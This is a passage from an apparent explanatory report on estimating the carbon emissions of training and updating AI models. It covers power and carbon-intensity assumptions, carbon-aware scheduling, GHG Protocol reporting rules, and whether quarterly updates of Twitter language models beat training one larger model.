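The search had in fact used a small substitute task to save time and money, as Patterson and colleagues, who included everyone behind the original search, explained two years later. It trained a smaller model, Transformer (base), on an eighth as much text per step, little enough for a single chip. On a P100, that takes 12 hours for 100,000 steps:

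979 million ÷ 100,000 × 12 hours × 1 chip = 117,000 chip-hours

The estimate was therefore 18.7 times too high, and the corrected figure for the same GPUs in an average American data centre is 15.2 tonnes. Google had actually run the search on its own faster TPU v2 chips in an efficient data centre in Georgia. For that set-up, Patterson and colleagues calculated 3.2 tonnes, 1/88 of the original figure. Outsiders can trace the correction to 15.2 tonnes through published papers, although the details were scattered across several sections. The 3.2-tonne figure depends on Google's own measurements.

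The 2019 paper also contained the correct running time. Its results table lists the search as 32,623 hours on one TPU v2, almost exactly the time Google's researchers later used. Strubell and colleagues left that row's emissions blank because the chip's power consumption wasn't public. The mistake was in the GPU equivalent, which they could convert to emissions.

The power figure used by Strubell and colleagues was, if anything, too low. They used 189 watts per P100 GPU, including its share of CPU and memory power. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts for Transformer (big), although their figure also included fans, power supplies and network switches. An error of about a third in power was small compared with the 18.7-fold error in the amount of computation.

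The press then made the figure more misleading by presenting it as the emissions from training one model. The figure was for a search, which produces a design that developers can reuse many times. Patterson and colleagues calculated that using the Evolved Transformer for one later chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

### Which errors cancel in a comparison

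Suppose the newspaper compares two plans on the same H100s in the same data centre. All its updates together need 500 chip-hours, and a larger model needs 1,000. At the chips' rated power, the plans use 350 and 700 kilowatt-hours. With 600 watts and Olmo 3's factors, they use 626 and 1,253. The larger model needs twice as much either way, because an error in the power figure or the PUE multiplies both totals equally. But the electricity saved rises from 350 to 626 kilowatt-hours, so an estimate of the emissions avoided is still wrong even if the ranking is right.

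Errors in power cancel only if both plans keep the chips equally busy. If the updates averaged 350 watts and the larger model 650, as in some of Olmo 3's stages, the larger model would use 3.7 times as much electricity, rather than the twice as much expected at equal power. Excluding reinforcement learning and preference training, the average power of Olmo 3's stages differs by a factor of about two. A static comparison of training runs on identical chips is therefore fairly safe when the chip-hours differ by much more than a factor of two, and doubtful when they are close.

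For everyday use, a fixed power figure tends to favour the larger model. In Fischer's test, it overstated the energy use of small models by up to 40% and understated that of large ones by up to 40%. At those extremes, a large model that used 2.3 times as much energy as a small one would appear to use the same amount. CodeCarbon's readings were too low for both, but by similar proportions, so they would distort the ratio by no more than about 14%. CodeCarbon is therefore the better tool for choosing between two models on one machine, although a fixed power figure may come closer to the true total for a mid-sized model.

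Little of the error cancels when the plans run on different chips. In runs where Google and OpenAI measured the power drawn by each chip and its server, the power rating overstated the TPU v3's draw by 45 to 84% but slightly understated the V100's. Using ratings for both would therefore overstate the TPU's energy use relative to the V100's. Mixing methods, such as using a tracker for one plan and a power rating for the other, causes a similar problem.

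Errors in chip-hours don't cancel either, unless both figures come from the same kind of record. For the Twitter update, the estimate based on parameters and tokens was less than a hundredth of the one based on running time. If a developer used logged hours for the updates but estimated the larger model's hours from its size, the larger model's emissions could look far lower than they are, even with an accurate power figure.

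## How much does the choice of electricity figure matter?

Most errors in power figures change an emissions estimate by less than a factor of two. Carbon intensity, the last factor in the calculation, can change it by more than a hundred. The quarterly Twitter update used an estimated 40.32 kilowatt-hours, and its emissions depend on where that electricity came from:

| Electricity source | Grams per kilowatt-hour | Emissions from 40.32 kilowatt-hours |
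|---|---|---|
| Run-of-river hydropower, Finland | 4 | 0.16 kg |
| UK grid | 153 | 6.17 kg |
| Utility in Austin, Texas | 332 | 13.4 kg |
| Gas turbines at the data centre | 640 | 25.8 kg |

All four carbon intensities come from real estimates for AI models. Reunamo, Peltonen and colleagues (2025) used 4 grams in *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* for six small language models they trained on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs on hydropower. The 153 grams is Attanasio and colleagues' figure for the UK. Morrison and colleagues got the 332 grams for Olmo 3 from their data centre's operator and its power provider, Austin Energy. The 640 grams is the default in Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, an online tool that estimates the emissions from using AI models.

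Training the six Finnish models used 23.4 megawatt-hours in total, which comes to 94 kilograms of emissions at 4 grams per kilowatt-hour. At the Texas figure, the same training would have emitted 7.8 tonnes.

### What a carbon intensity includes

An annual average divides a grid's emissions over a year by the electricity it supplied. An hourly figure does the same for a single hour, so it is lower on a windy night than on a still winter evening. The choice between them matters most for short jobs. The Twitter update would have taken 16.8 hours on eight chips, so all of it could have run during one windy spell. A three-month run covers many kinds of weather, so the annual average is usually good enough.

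Hourly and annual figures can both be averages over all the power stations on a grid. A marginal figure covers only the plant that raises its output to meet extra demand. Suppose a grid gets 70% of its electricity from wind and nuclear power and 30% from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Counting only emissions from burning fuel, the grid's average is 120 grams, and the Twitter update would emit 4.8 kilograms. But if a gas plant has to burn more fuel to supply the update, the marginal figure is 400 grams and the estimate rises to 16.1 kilograms. An average suits an attributional count, which gives each user a share of existing emissions, while a marginal figure suits a consequential count, which estimates how much running the job changes emissions.

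Companies also have to decide whether to count the clean power they buy. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines a location-based figure as the average for the grid where a company operates, and a market-based figure as one that reflects the company's own purchases. If the newspaper trains its model on a December night and buys certificates for solar power generated in June, its market-based emissions can be zero while its location-based emissions stay at 6.17 kilograms. If LUMI receives its hydropower through the public grid, the Finnish figure of 4 grams is also market-based, and a location-based estimate would use the Finnish average instead.

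Finally, a direct figure counts only the gases released in generating electricity, mostly by burning fuel. A life-cycle figure adds emissions from building the power station and from extracting and transporting its fuel, including methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines. A run-of-river hydroelectric plant burns no fuel, so the 4 grams presumably comes from building and maintaining it.

The ML Emissions Calculator and CodeCarbon both use location-based averages and don't calculate marginal emissions. CodeCarbon can use stored or live data without recording which, so readers often can't tell whether a published estimate uses an annual or hourly figure, or a direct or life-cycle one.

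Even a location-based figure can be for the wrong location. Morrison and colleagues generated some of Olmo 3's training text on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, and estimated the emissions at 675 tonnes. They appear to have used the carbon intensity of Austin, Texas, because multiplying Frontier's chip-hours by 200 watts, the Texas data centre's overheads and the Texas carbon intensity of 332 grams gives exactly that total. The true emissions could be higher or lower.

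National averages have a similar problem. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) found that the electricity used by 403 of the country's largest data centres had a carbon intensity 52% above the national average of 369 grams. At that intensity, about 561 grams, the Twitter update would emit 22.6 kilograms instead of 14.9.

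### Data centres with their own gas turbines

A regional figure is based on the power stations that feed the local grid. If a data centre runs on its own gas turbines, its emissions depend on those turbines, however much nuclear power or hydropower the grid uses. The error from using the regional figure grows if the grid gets cleaner, because the turbines keep emitting about as much per kilowatt-hour as before.

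xAI, which develops the Grok models, is building such a supply in Southaven, Mississippi, for its Colossus supercomputers near Memphis. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026), the plant could generate up to 1,240 megawatts and emit over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The emissions figure comes from xAI's permit application. State regulators have since approved 41 turbines that will run continuously, as Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports. Among the power stations run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's main utility, only the Cumberland coal plant emits more than the xAI site could, according to the Nashville radio station WPLN. Cumberland emitted about 9.4 million tons in 2023.

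The turbines will probably power training as well as everyday use. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, reports that only the first Colossus site draws firm power from the grid and that xAI is training Grok-5 at the other two.

The permit figures allow a rough check on the 640-gram default. A 1,240-megawatt plant running all year would generate 10.9 million megawatt-hours. Dividing 6 million tons by that output gives 500 to 550 grams per kilowatt-hour, depending on whether the tons are American or metric. At that rate, the Twitter update would emit 20 to 22 kilograms. The default might be higher because it includes methane leaks or assumes less efficient turbines. Both the default and this estimate are well above the 332 grams for Austin.

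Many more such plants may follow. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, counted at least 74 large gas plants that developers plan to build to supply American data centres directly, 32 of them in Texas (Texas Tribune, 2026). According to a Bloomberg analysis, plants of this kind could raise the US power industry's emissions by 20%, or by as much as a third if they ran at full capacity (Fortune, 2026). Developers may never build some of these plants, and permits give the maximum a plant could emit. Still, anyone estimating a recent model's emissions needs to know who generates the electricity as well as where the data centre is.

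### Moving training to cleaner hours and places

A developer can lower the carbon intensity of a job by delaying it until the grid is cleaner or by running it where the grid is cleaner. *CATS* (2026) calls these temporal and spatial shifting. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge and colleagues, 2022), an early study of both methods for AI, tracked electricity use in short time steps and applied a separate carbon intensity to each region. The choice of region affected emissions most. Time of day also mattered, but mainly for short jobs.

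Google now routinely schedules flexible computing work, including AI training, for the hours when electricity is cleanest. To choose those hours, its system combines hourly forecasts of each local grid's carbon intensity with forecasts of each data centre's computing demand. This account comes from *Google data centers shift their computations to cleaner times and locations*, a case study by Electricity Maps, which sells Google the carbon forecasts.

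Estimates of the savings vary widely. Ul Rehman, in *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026), used UK grid data to test a scheduler for AI training and reports savings of 28 to 34% in realistic conditions and over 50% in the best ones. A 30% saving would cut the Twitter update's emissions from 6.2 to 4.3 kilograms.

*OpenDC-STEAM* (2026) found much smaller savings from delaying jobs than earlier research, which had reported up to 40%. It simulated the workloads of three computing systems in 158 regions and let jobs wait for up to 24 hours. This cut emissions from electricity by an average of 2.1%, 0.7% and 2.9% for the three workloads. The saving exceeded 2% in fewer than half of the 474 combinations of workload and region, and it exceeded 5% in the best cases.

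One reason for the gap is that the earlier research counted only the electricity used by the jobs themselves, while a real data centre also powers machines that are waiting for work. Take the metered H100 servers described earlier, which drew about 7.67 kilowatts when busy and 1.8 when idle. Suppose a server has 12 hours of work to do in a day, and the grid emits 200 grams per kilowatt-hour for the first half of the day and 100 for the second:

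| When the job runs | Emissions from the job | Emissions from the server all day |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours | 18.4 kg | 20.6 kg |
| Last 12 hours | 9.2 kg | 13.5 kg |
| Saving | 50% | 34% |

The saving shrinks further if the data centre has other machines that sit idle all day, or if the grid's carbon intensity barely changes from hour to hour. Ul Rehman's abstract doesn't specify whether its savings allow for idle machines.

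Schedulers can also cause congestion by sending every job to the same low-carbon hours. *COAST* (2026) proposes a method for recommending start times that accounts for this. A cluster that is already busy around the clock can reschedule little of its work. For a typical training job, the simulated savings of a few percent seem a safer assumption than 30%, unless the developer has spare capacity and a grid whose carbon intensity varies widely over the day.

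### Can shifting fail to cut total emissions?

All these savings could be overstated. Suppose a grid averages 200 grams per kilowatt-hour in the evening and 100 at night because the wind picks up, but a gas plant meets any extra demand at both times. Moving a job to the night halves its emissions as calculated from these averages, but total emissions don't change, because the gas plant burns less fuel in the evening and the same amount more at night. Total emissions do fall if the night is so windy that the grid operator would otherwise have to switch turbines off.

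Moving a training job to another region has the same weakness. If a Finnish hydropower plant would have sold all its electricity anyway and a new customer takes some of it, someone else has to buy from another plant, which may burn gas.

In GHG Protocol's consultation on its electricity rules, some respondents argued that shifting demand to cleaner hours or regions has a real effect on emissions and that companies' reports should reflect it. Others doubted that it leads to meaningful reductions.

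Marginal figures are the natural way to settle the question, but analysts disagree on how to calculate them. Extra demand makes existing plants run more (the operating margin). If the demand lasts, it can also lead someone to build a new plant (the build margin). A GHG Protocol slide presentation lists how to weight the two among its open questions. One 40-kilowatt-hour update won't lead to a new plant, but a data centre that trains models for years might, and that plant could be a wind farm or a gas turbine.

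Savings calculated from average figures therefore show how much a developer's reported emissions would fall. Total emissions could fall by less, or for some jobs not at all.

### Eleven updates and one long run

The newspaper's quarterly plan spreads its electricity use over three years, so a single carbon intensity won't be accurate for the whole period. If each of the eleven updates uses 40.32 kilowatt-hours, they emit 67.9 kilograms in total at a constant 153 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the grid's carbon intensity instead falls by 10% each year, the total is 60.7 kilograms.

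Emissions can also rise. If the data centre switches to its own gas turbines for the third year, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, the last four updates emit 103 kilograms and bring the total to 144 kilograms.

The updates are also easier to schedule for times when electricity is cleaner. A job that takes less than a day can wait for a windy weekend, and few readers would notice if an update came out on Monday instead of Friday. A larger model's training run might last for months, and pausing it whenever the grid is dirtier would leave expensive chips idle and delay the release. Its developer can still choose a clean region at the start, which usually matters more than timing. Everyday use has the least flexible timing, because readers expect an answer within seconds, but the newspaper could still send their questions to a data centre on a cleaner grid.

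Timing therefore gives the updates an advantage, though probably a modest one. Location can affect either plan's emissions far more. The eleven updates would emit 284 kilograms if they ran on power from gas turbines. A larger model trained on Finnish hydropower could use 71,000 kilowatt-hours, 160 times as much electricity, before emitting the same amount. That difference would come from the power supply, so it would be almost no help in judging whether updating is more efficient than training a larger model.

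*ClimateGPT* (Thulke, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the CO2 from fine-tuning its 7-billion-parameter model as a tiny fraction of the CO2 from producing Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B. The fine-tuning ran on a cluster powered entirely by hydropower, so the difference in CO2 can reflect cleaner electricity as well as less computation. A comparison of training methods should use the same carbon intensity for both, or also give the kilowatt-hours.

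### The GHG Protocol's new electricity rules

Many companies report emissions from purchased electricity under the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance*, which dates from 2015. It requires a location-based figure and, where a company has contracts or certificates for its electricity, a market-based one as well. (Fuel that a company burns in its own turbines falls under scope 1, the category for direct emissions.)

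The GHG Protocol has proposed stricter rules for both market-based and location-based figures. For market-based figures, large companies would have to match their clean-power purchases to their electricity use hour by hour, and buy the power from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it. Solar certificates from June would then no longer cover electricity used on a December night. For location-based figures, companies would have to use the most precise carbon intensity that is free, public and from a credible source.

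The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies. Supporters argued that it would make claims more accurate and direct money to new clean power where and when companies need it. Critics feared that the extra cost and difficulty would discourage companies from buying clean power at all.

The Protocol's standards board hasn't chosen between them. In an informal poll at its July meeting, a supermajority supported developing two separate market-based measures, each with its own requirements and permitted claims (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). The board hasn't decided whether companies would have to report both. The GHG Protocol is also merging its corporate standards with the International Organization for Standardization's. The plan is for companies to report physical emissions,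 market-based emissions and the effects of their actions separately, using consequential methods for the last of these (GHG Protocol, 2026). A joint consultation is due in the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026).

Some hourly reporting will arrive sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will newly require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*. Google already tracks its clean energy with hourly certificates, according to Stauffer (2026), in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*.

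If the newspaper starts its quarterly plan in January 2027, the new standard will come out before the last updates. The newspaper may then calculate emissions for early and late updates under different rules, even if the updates use the same amount of electricity. If it logged the kilowatt-hours, place and hours of each training run, it could recalculate all the emissions in the same way.

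## What did the direct comparison of quarterly updates and a single larger model find?

Attanasio and colleagues compared the quality and emissions of a model updated quarterly on Twitter data with those of larger models that were not updated. The updated model performed slightly worse and, by their count, emitted 187 times as much CO2 as the best of the larger models. The quality result holds for the tasks they used, but the carbon ratio depends almost entirely on which training runs they counted.

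### The case for updating

The chain starts from RoBERTa-base, a model that predicts hidden tokens in a text. Developers usually fine-tune it to sort texts into categories, such as hateful and harmless tweets, and rarely use it to write text as a chatbot does.

Loureiro and colleagues tested how quickly such a model becomes outdated on Twitter. They kept 300,000 tweets from each quarter of 2020 and 2021 out of the training data and measured each version's pseudo-perplexity on them. To calculate it, they hid one token at a time, recorded the probability the model gave to the correct token, and averaged the results on a logarithmic scale. A score of 4 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

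| Version trained on tweets up to | Score on tweets from late 2020 | Score on tweets from late 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 4.93 | 5.36 |
| End of 2020 | 4.36 | 4.86 |
| End of 2021 | 4.26 | 4.46 |

The version from the end of 2020 did 11% worse on tweets from a year later than on tweets from its own period. Across all versions, Loureiro and colleagues put the typical loss after a year at almost 10%. The 11% drop was partly because late-2021 tweets were harder to predict, since even the newest version did worse on them than on late-2020 tweets. But the year-old version still did 9% worse than the newest one on late-2021 tweets.

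The newer versions had also seen more tweets in total, which could have improved them regardless of when the tweets were written. To check this, Loureiro and colleagues trained one version on twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021 instead of updating it with tweets from the fourth. On fourth-quarter tweets, the extra older data brought only about 30% of the improvement that the real update did, so most of the benefit came from the tweets being new.

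Some of the predictions show what the models learned from the updates. Given the sentence "I keep forgetting to bring a ...", the version from early 2020 predicted "bag", and the next two versions predicted "mask". Only the version from the end of 2021 completed "Looking forward to watching ... Game tonight!" with "Squid".

A company that uses the model to find abusive tweets needs it to flag the right tweets, not guess missing words. Loureiro and colleagues hardly tested how well it does this. They ran two versions on TweetEval, a set of seven tweet classification tasks, but only to check that the training had worked.

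### Twelve versions on seven tasks

Attanasio and colleagues used TweetEval as their main test. Its tasks are to pick the emoji that went with a tweet and to recognise emotion, hate speech, irony, offensive language, sentiment and stance (whether the writer is for or against something). They fine-tuned the original model and the eleven updates released by September 2022 on each task.

They did the same with two sizes of RoBERTa and two of BERTweet, none of which were updated. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (*BERTweet*, 2020) trained the smaller BERTweet from scratch on 850 million English tweets, nearly all posted between January 2012 and August 2019.

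Fine-tuning results vary by chance, so Attanasio and colleagues ran every combination of model and task five times, each with a different random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. They scored the results by macro-F1. The F1 score for a category combines the share of tweets the model put there that belong there with the share of tweets belonging there that the model found. Macro-F1 averages these scores, giving every category equal weight however rare it is, and a perfect score is 100.

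| Model | Parameters | Average F1 | Emissions as Attanasio and colleagues count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Twitter version (2019) | 110 million | 64.30 | 0.17 kg |
| After eleven updates (2022) | 110 million | 63.31 | 80.38 kg |
| BERTweet-base, never updated | 110 million | 63.86 | 0.10 kg |
| RoBERTa-large, never updated | 335 million | 64.22 | 0.69 kg |
| BERTweet-large, never updated | 335 million | 66.64 | 0.43 kg |

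None of the eleven updates beat the original version on average. The last one scored 0.99 points lower, and two-thirds of that drop came from hate speech, where scores varied more between seeds than on any other task except stance. The decline could therefore be due to chance, but there is little sign of improvement either. Attanasio and colleagues tested two of the later versions for significant gains over the original and found only one gain, on stance, in the version from the end of 2021. One update later, the stance score was below the original's again.

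In Loureiro and colleagues' own tests, by contrast, TweetEval scores rose with updating, from 63.8 for the first version to 66.2 for the one from the end of 2021. Nearly all of that rise came from irony detection, where the first version had scored only 48.0. When Attanasio and colleagues repeated the task, the same version scored about 27 points higher, which they attribute to random differences in how the runs start. Loureiro and colleagues don't say whether they averaged several runs, so the apparent benefit of updating may have come from a single unlucky run of the first version.

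BERTweet-large beat the last update by 3.3 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant on five of the seven tasks. Size seems to explain much of this gap, since the large versions of RoBERTa and BERTweet scored about 3 points higher than the base versions. But the last update scored slightly below BERTweet-base, a model of the same size trained on older tweets.

The lead of BERTweet-large may be a little inflated. The irony task uses tweets from 2014 and 2015 that carried the hashtag #irony, and Loureiro and colleagues warn that BERTweet may have learned from some of them with the hashtag still attached. Without the irony task, the lead over the last update shrinks to about 2 points. (The seven scores listed for BERTweet-large average 66.35, not 66.64, so the published table probably contains a misprint. It is too small to change the ranking.)

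Attanasio and colleagues conclude that there is "very limited evidence" to justify continued training. They think it is better to train a more capable model once than to keep adapting smaller ones.

They also point out the test's main weakness, which is that every tweet in TweetEval dates from 2018 or earlier, before the period the updates cover. Learning about 2021 is unlikely to help a model judge the tone of a tweet from 2016. TweetEval can show whether updates damage a model's general skills, and mostly they didn't, but it can't show whether they keep the model current.

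Attanasio and colleagues also tested the twelve models on 3,000 tweets about the 2020 American presidential election, which people had labelled as hateful or not. The version updated with tweets from the last quarter of 2020 did worst, although it should have had the advantage. They suspect that tweets posted just after the election worsened its performance. The result is only weak evidence against updating, because it comes from a single small dataset in which 88% of the tweets had the same label.

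### Where the 187-fold ratio comes from

The 80.38 kilograms consists of ten updates at 6.17 kilograms each, a larger last update at 18.51, and 0.17 for fine-tuning. The 0.43 kilograms for BERTweet-large is for fine-tuning alone. Attanasio and colleagues treat both BERTweet-large and the first Twitter version as existing models, so they leave out the emissions from training them. The ratio therefore includes eleven training runs for the updated model and none for BERTweet-large.

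The missing runs can be estimated in the same way as the updates, with 300 watts per chip and 153 grams per kilowatt-hour. Neither paper gives these totals. They follow from the running times that the developers reported:

| Omitted training run | Chip-hours | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Twitter version: 8 V100s for about 15 days | 2,880 | 864 kWh | 132 kg |
| BERTweet-base: 8 V100s for about 4 weeks | 5,376 | 1,613 kWh | 247 kg |

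The first version and its eleven updates then come to about 213 kilograms, compared with 247 for BERTweet-base. With running times as rough as "about 4 weeks", the two totals are roughly equal. Because both assume the same carbon intensity, this is a comparison of electricity use. BERTweet's actual emissions depend on where VinAI, the Vietnamese company that developed it, ran its chips.

BERTweet-large is harder to cost. Nguyen and colleagues only promise a large version as future work, and they give no running time for it. If its developers trained it on as much text as the base model, its threefold size suggests about 750 kilograms. This is a guess, but it is enough to show how much the boundary matters:

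| What counts | Chain of updates | BERTweet-large |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the current version | 0.17 kg | 0.43 kg |
| Fine-tuning and updates, but no initial training | 80.4 kg | 0.43 kg |
| All training on tweets | 213 kg | Roughly 750 kg |

The larger model emits less than the chain only in the middle row, which Attanasio and colleagues used. Even the last row leaves out the original training of RoBERTa-base, on which the whole chain depends. BERTweet started from random weights, so it has no earlier training to count.

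The middle row is a fair comparison for a team deciding whether to produce another update, by reasoning similar to the consequential count described earlier. The team can still avoid the next 6.17 kilograms, but it cannot undo BERTweet's training. Even if a thousand projects shared the 750 kilograms from that training equally, each would take on only 0.75 kilograms.

But the Twitter versions are free to download too. Downloading the latest one requires no new pretraining, as with BERTweet-large, and fine-tuning it produces lower emissions. A user who adopts every new version has to repeat the fine-tuning, and the emissions from this total about 2 kilograms over twelve versions.

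The defence also fails for a developer who would have to train the larger model first. If we guess that training BERTweet-large emitted 750 kilograms, it would have emitted as much as training the first Twitter version plus about 100 ordinary updates, or 25 years of quarterly updates. If the true figure is half that, the equivalent is still about 40 updates, or ten years.

On the TweetEval tasks, the updates brought no measurable benefit, so any emissions from them were wasted, whether 6 kilograms or 80. But that result doesn't make a larger model the lower-carbon choice for someone who needs a current model and has to train it.

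### Do updates help when the tweets are recent?

In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) tested ten models on five tasks. The models included both sizes of BERTweet and several versions from the Twitter chain, which Camacho-Collados had helped to build. For three of the tasks, the test tweets dated from between September 2020 and November 2021, so only some of the models had seen text from that time.

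They fine-tuned every model in two ways. In one, all the labelled examples came from before the test period. In the other, some came from the test period itself, with the total number unchanged. The older examples cost the models 4.5 points on average in detecting hate speech, 2.4 in finding the names of people, places and organisations, and 1.7 in working out what a name refers to. They made little difference to recognising topics and none to sentiment. (Part of the loss on hate speech arose because the share of hateful tweets had changed between the two periods.)

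The versions that had read tweets from the test period benefited about as much from newer examples as those that hadn't, though they should have needed them less if continued training kept a model current. In finding names, newer examples improved scores by 3.5% for the versions that had read such tweets and 3.8% for those that hadn't. In working out what a name refers to, the improvements were 2.1% and 1.9%.

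Fresh labelled data did help, and using it requires only new fine-tuning. By Attanasio and colleagues' estimates, fine-tuning emits about a thirty-sixth as much as a quarterly update, although someone has to label the examples. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found a similar benefit with a much larger model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned to classify the causes of software security flaws. Its accuracy on the following year's flaws was 2.6 points higher on average when the training examples came only from the most recent year instead of all earlier years.

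For sorting tweets, then, the case against quarterly updates looks stronger than it did in 2022. The newspaper's model has a different job.

### Models that have to know the news

A tweet usually contains most of what a model needs to judge its tone, but a question about who won an election doesn't contain the answer, so the model must have learned it in training or look it up. *FutureBench* (2026) tested six models on 1,802 questions about events after their training cutoffs, and they got few right without a text to consult. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) found that models do reasonably well on questions with stable answers and worse on those that require more recent answers.

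In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tracked the decline in accuracy using 31,510 questions that a language model wrote from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024. They tested eight models that are now well out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 58% to 52% over the period. On true-or-false questions it fell from 65% to 51%, about the level of guessing, partly because two of the models increasingly refused to answer.

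Their results also allow a rough comparison between a large, older model and a small, newer one. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but it is certainly far larger than Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. These are their scores on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get 25%:

| Model | Training cutoff | Questions from 2020 | Questions from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
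| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 43.3% |

GPT-4 was still ahead on news that was not in its training data, which fits Attanasio and colleagues' argument for one capable model. But its lead had shrunk from 23 points to 8. The two models differ in many ways besides size and age, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Dai and colleagues gave some models up to five relevant news articles with each question. This often raised accuracy, but the models still scored lower on later questions than on earlier ones. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its training cutoff than with no articles.

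None of these studies shows what an update would have changed, but Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They further trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages collected after that model's cutoff. They then used Dai and colleagues' news questions to compare each model before and after this training.

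Five of the six models improved on questions about events after their original cutoff. The average gain was 4.3 points of macro-F1, and the largest was 9 points, for OLMo 2 7B. Each model's average score on thirteen general tests changed by less than 1 point. The gains on news are probably somewhat overstated, because Öncel and colleagues tried two to nine learning rates (the size of the adjustments made in training) for each model and reported the best result.

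Some of the improvement also had little to do with learning the news. Averaging the changes in accuracy across the six models separates the two kinds of question:

| Question type | Change on events before the cutoff | Change on events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | +5.4 points | +4.6 points |
| Multiple choice | +0.5 points | +4.1 points |

On true-or-false questions, the models improved at least as much on old events as on new ones. They may have become better at answering such questions in general, or relearned old facts from web pages that appeared again in the update. Only the multiple-choice results look like evidence of new knowledge, with scores rising about 3.5 points more on new events than on old ones.

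In another check that supports the same conclusion, Öncel and colleagues wrote questions from pages published after the update's training text ended. The models still improved by 2.8 points on average. An update can't teach a model about later events, but it can teach the background to them. Comparing these models with ones updated on the same amount of older text, as Loureiro and colleagues did for tweets, would show how much of the gain depends on the text being recent.

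The updates also made the models forget. Across all the settings that Öncel and colleagues tried, a model lost roughly 0.6 previously correct answers for every new one it gained. The Llama models, which had the longest original training, usually gained the least. Updates may achieve less for models that have already been trained very heavily, but six models are too few to tell whether this pattern is general.

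### Which subjects benefit, and at what cost

How much an update helps depends on how quickly the subject changes. Li and colleagues measured this for their chain of 113 monthly updates using perplexity, the equivalent of pseudo-perplexity for models that predict the next token. They compared the updated models with one trained on text from the whole period up to July 2024. In the simplest version of the chain, the updated models matched the comparison model on documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing software library, when the documentation was as recent as their training text. On later documentation, their perplexity was about 19% higher than the comparison model's. For mathematics questions and NumPy, a much older library, the gap was no wider on later text.

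Li and colleagues also ran general tests that don't depend on the date. The starting model, trained on web text from May 2013, scored 48.5. After more than a decade's worth of updates, the chains scored between 48.8 and 50.1, depending on the method. As with TweetEval, training on years of newer text did little to improve scores on such tests.

Thomas and colleagues found similar differences between subjects. They gave existing models a small amount of further training on medical or scientific papers from a single year, then tested them on papers from the following year. Training on the most recent year's papers always worked best for medicine. It worked best in 12 of 18 cases for papers from arXiv, an online archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists.

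None of these later studies compares its gains with emissions, but we can roughly estimate the emissions from the updates in Öncel and colleagues' experiment. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 6 billion tokens takes about 250 billion billion operations. This would emit about 75 kilograms of CO2e, assuming 153 grams per kilowatt-hour and the chip speed, power and PUE used earlier for the newspaper's 1-billion-parameter model. That is nearly as much as all eleven Twitter updates together. The true figure is probably lower, because Öncel and colleagues used newer and faster chips.

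Much of that training may also be unnecessary. Performance levelled off within the first third of the run for the two models whose progress was tracked, so stopping there would cut the estimate to about 25 kilograms. Using 40 billion tokens of less carefully selected text would have raised the estimate to about 500 kilograms. Only one of the three models tested with this text improved, and only by 2 points.

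After the update, OLMo 2 7B correctly answered 5.8 more of every hundred multiple-choice questions about later events. Whether this gain justifies 25 to 75 kilograms of emissions depends on how many users ask such questions and whether a larger model would have answered them correctly anyway.

Öncel and colleagues' results allow only a loose comparison between an updated small model and a larger one, because the models come from different developers. OLMo 2 1B scored about 49 on questions about later news after its update, while Llama 3.2 3B, with three times as many parameters, scored 48.4 without an update. Repeat runs differed by more than that gap, so in this comparison a modest update did about as much for news questions as a threefold difference in size. By the same rough method, updating the smaller model would have emitted about 11 kilograms. Llama 3.2 3B reached 54.0 after the same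 kind of update.

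## How much energy does continued training save over starting again?

A developer that maintains its own model can make small updates to it, train a larger model, or train a replacement of the same size from random weights. For a model of fixed size, the energy used in training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed, so comparing token counts gives a first estimate of how much energy continued training saves.

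### Counting tokens

Suppose a developer trained the original model on D tokens and collects d new tokens before each of K updates. The first retraining from scratch processes D + d tokens, the next processes D + 2d, and the last processes D + Kd. The total is:

retraining from scratch = KD + dK(K + 1)/2

An update chain processes only the new tokens each time, plus some replayed old text to limit forgetting. If the developer replays r old tokens for every new one, the total is:

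update chain = Kd(1 + r)

Take a model whose original training covered 15 trillion tokens. Its developer makes four updates, each with 1 trillion new tokens and 0.3 trillion old ones:

| Update | Retraining from scratch | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Second | 17 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Third | 18 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Fourth | 19 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
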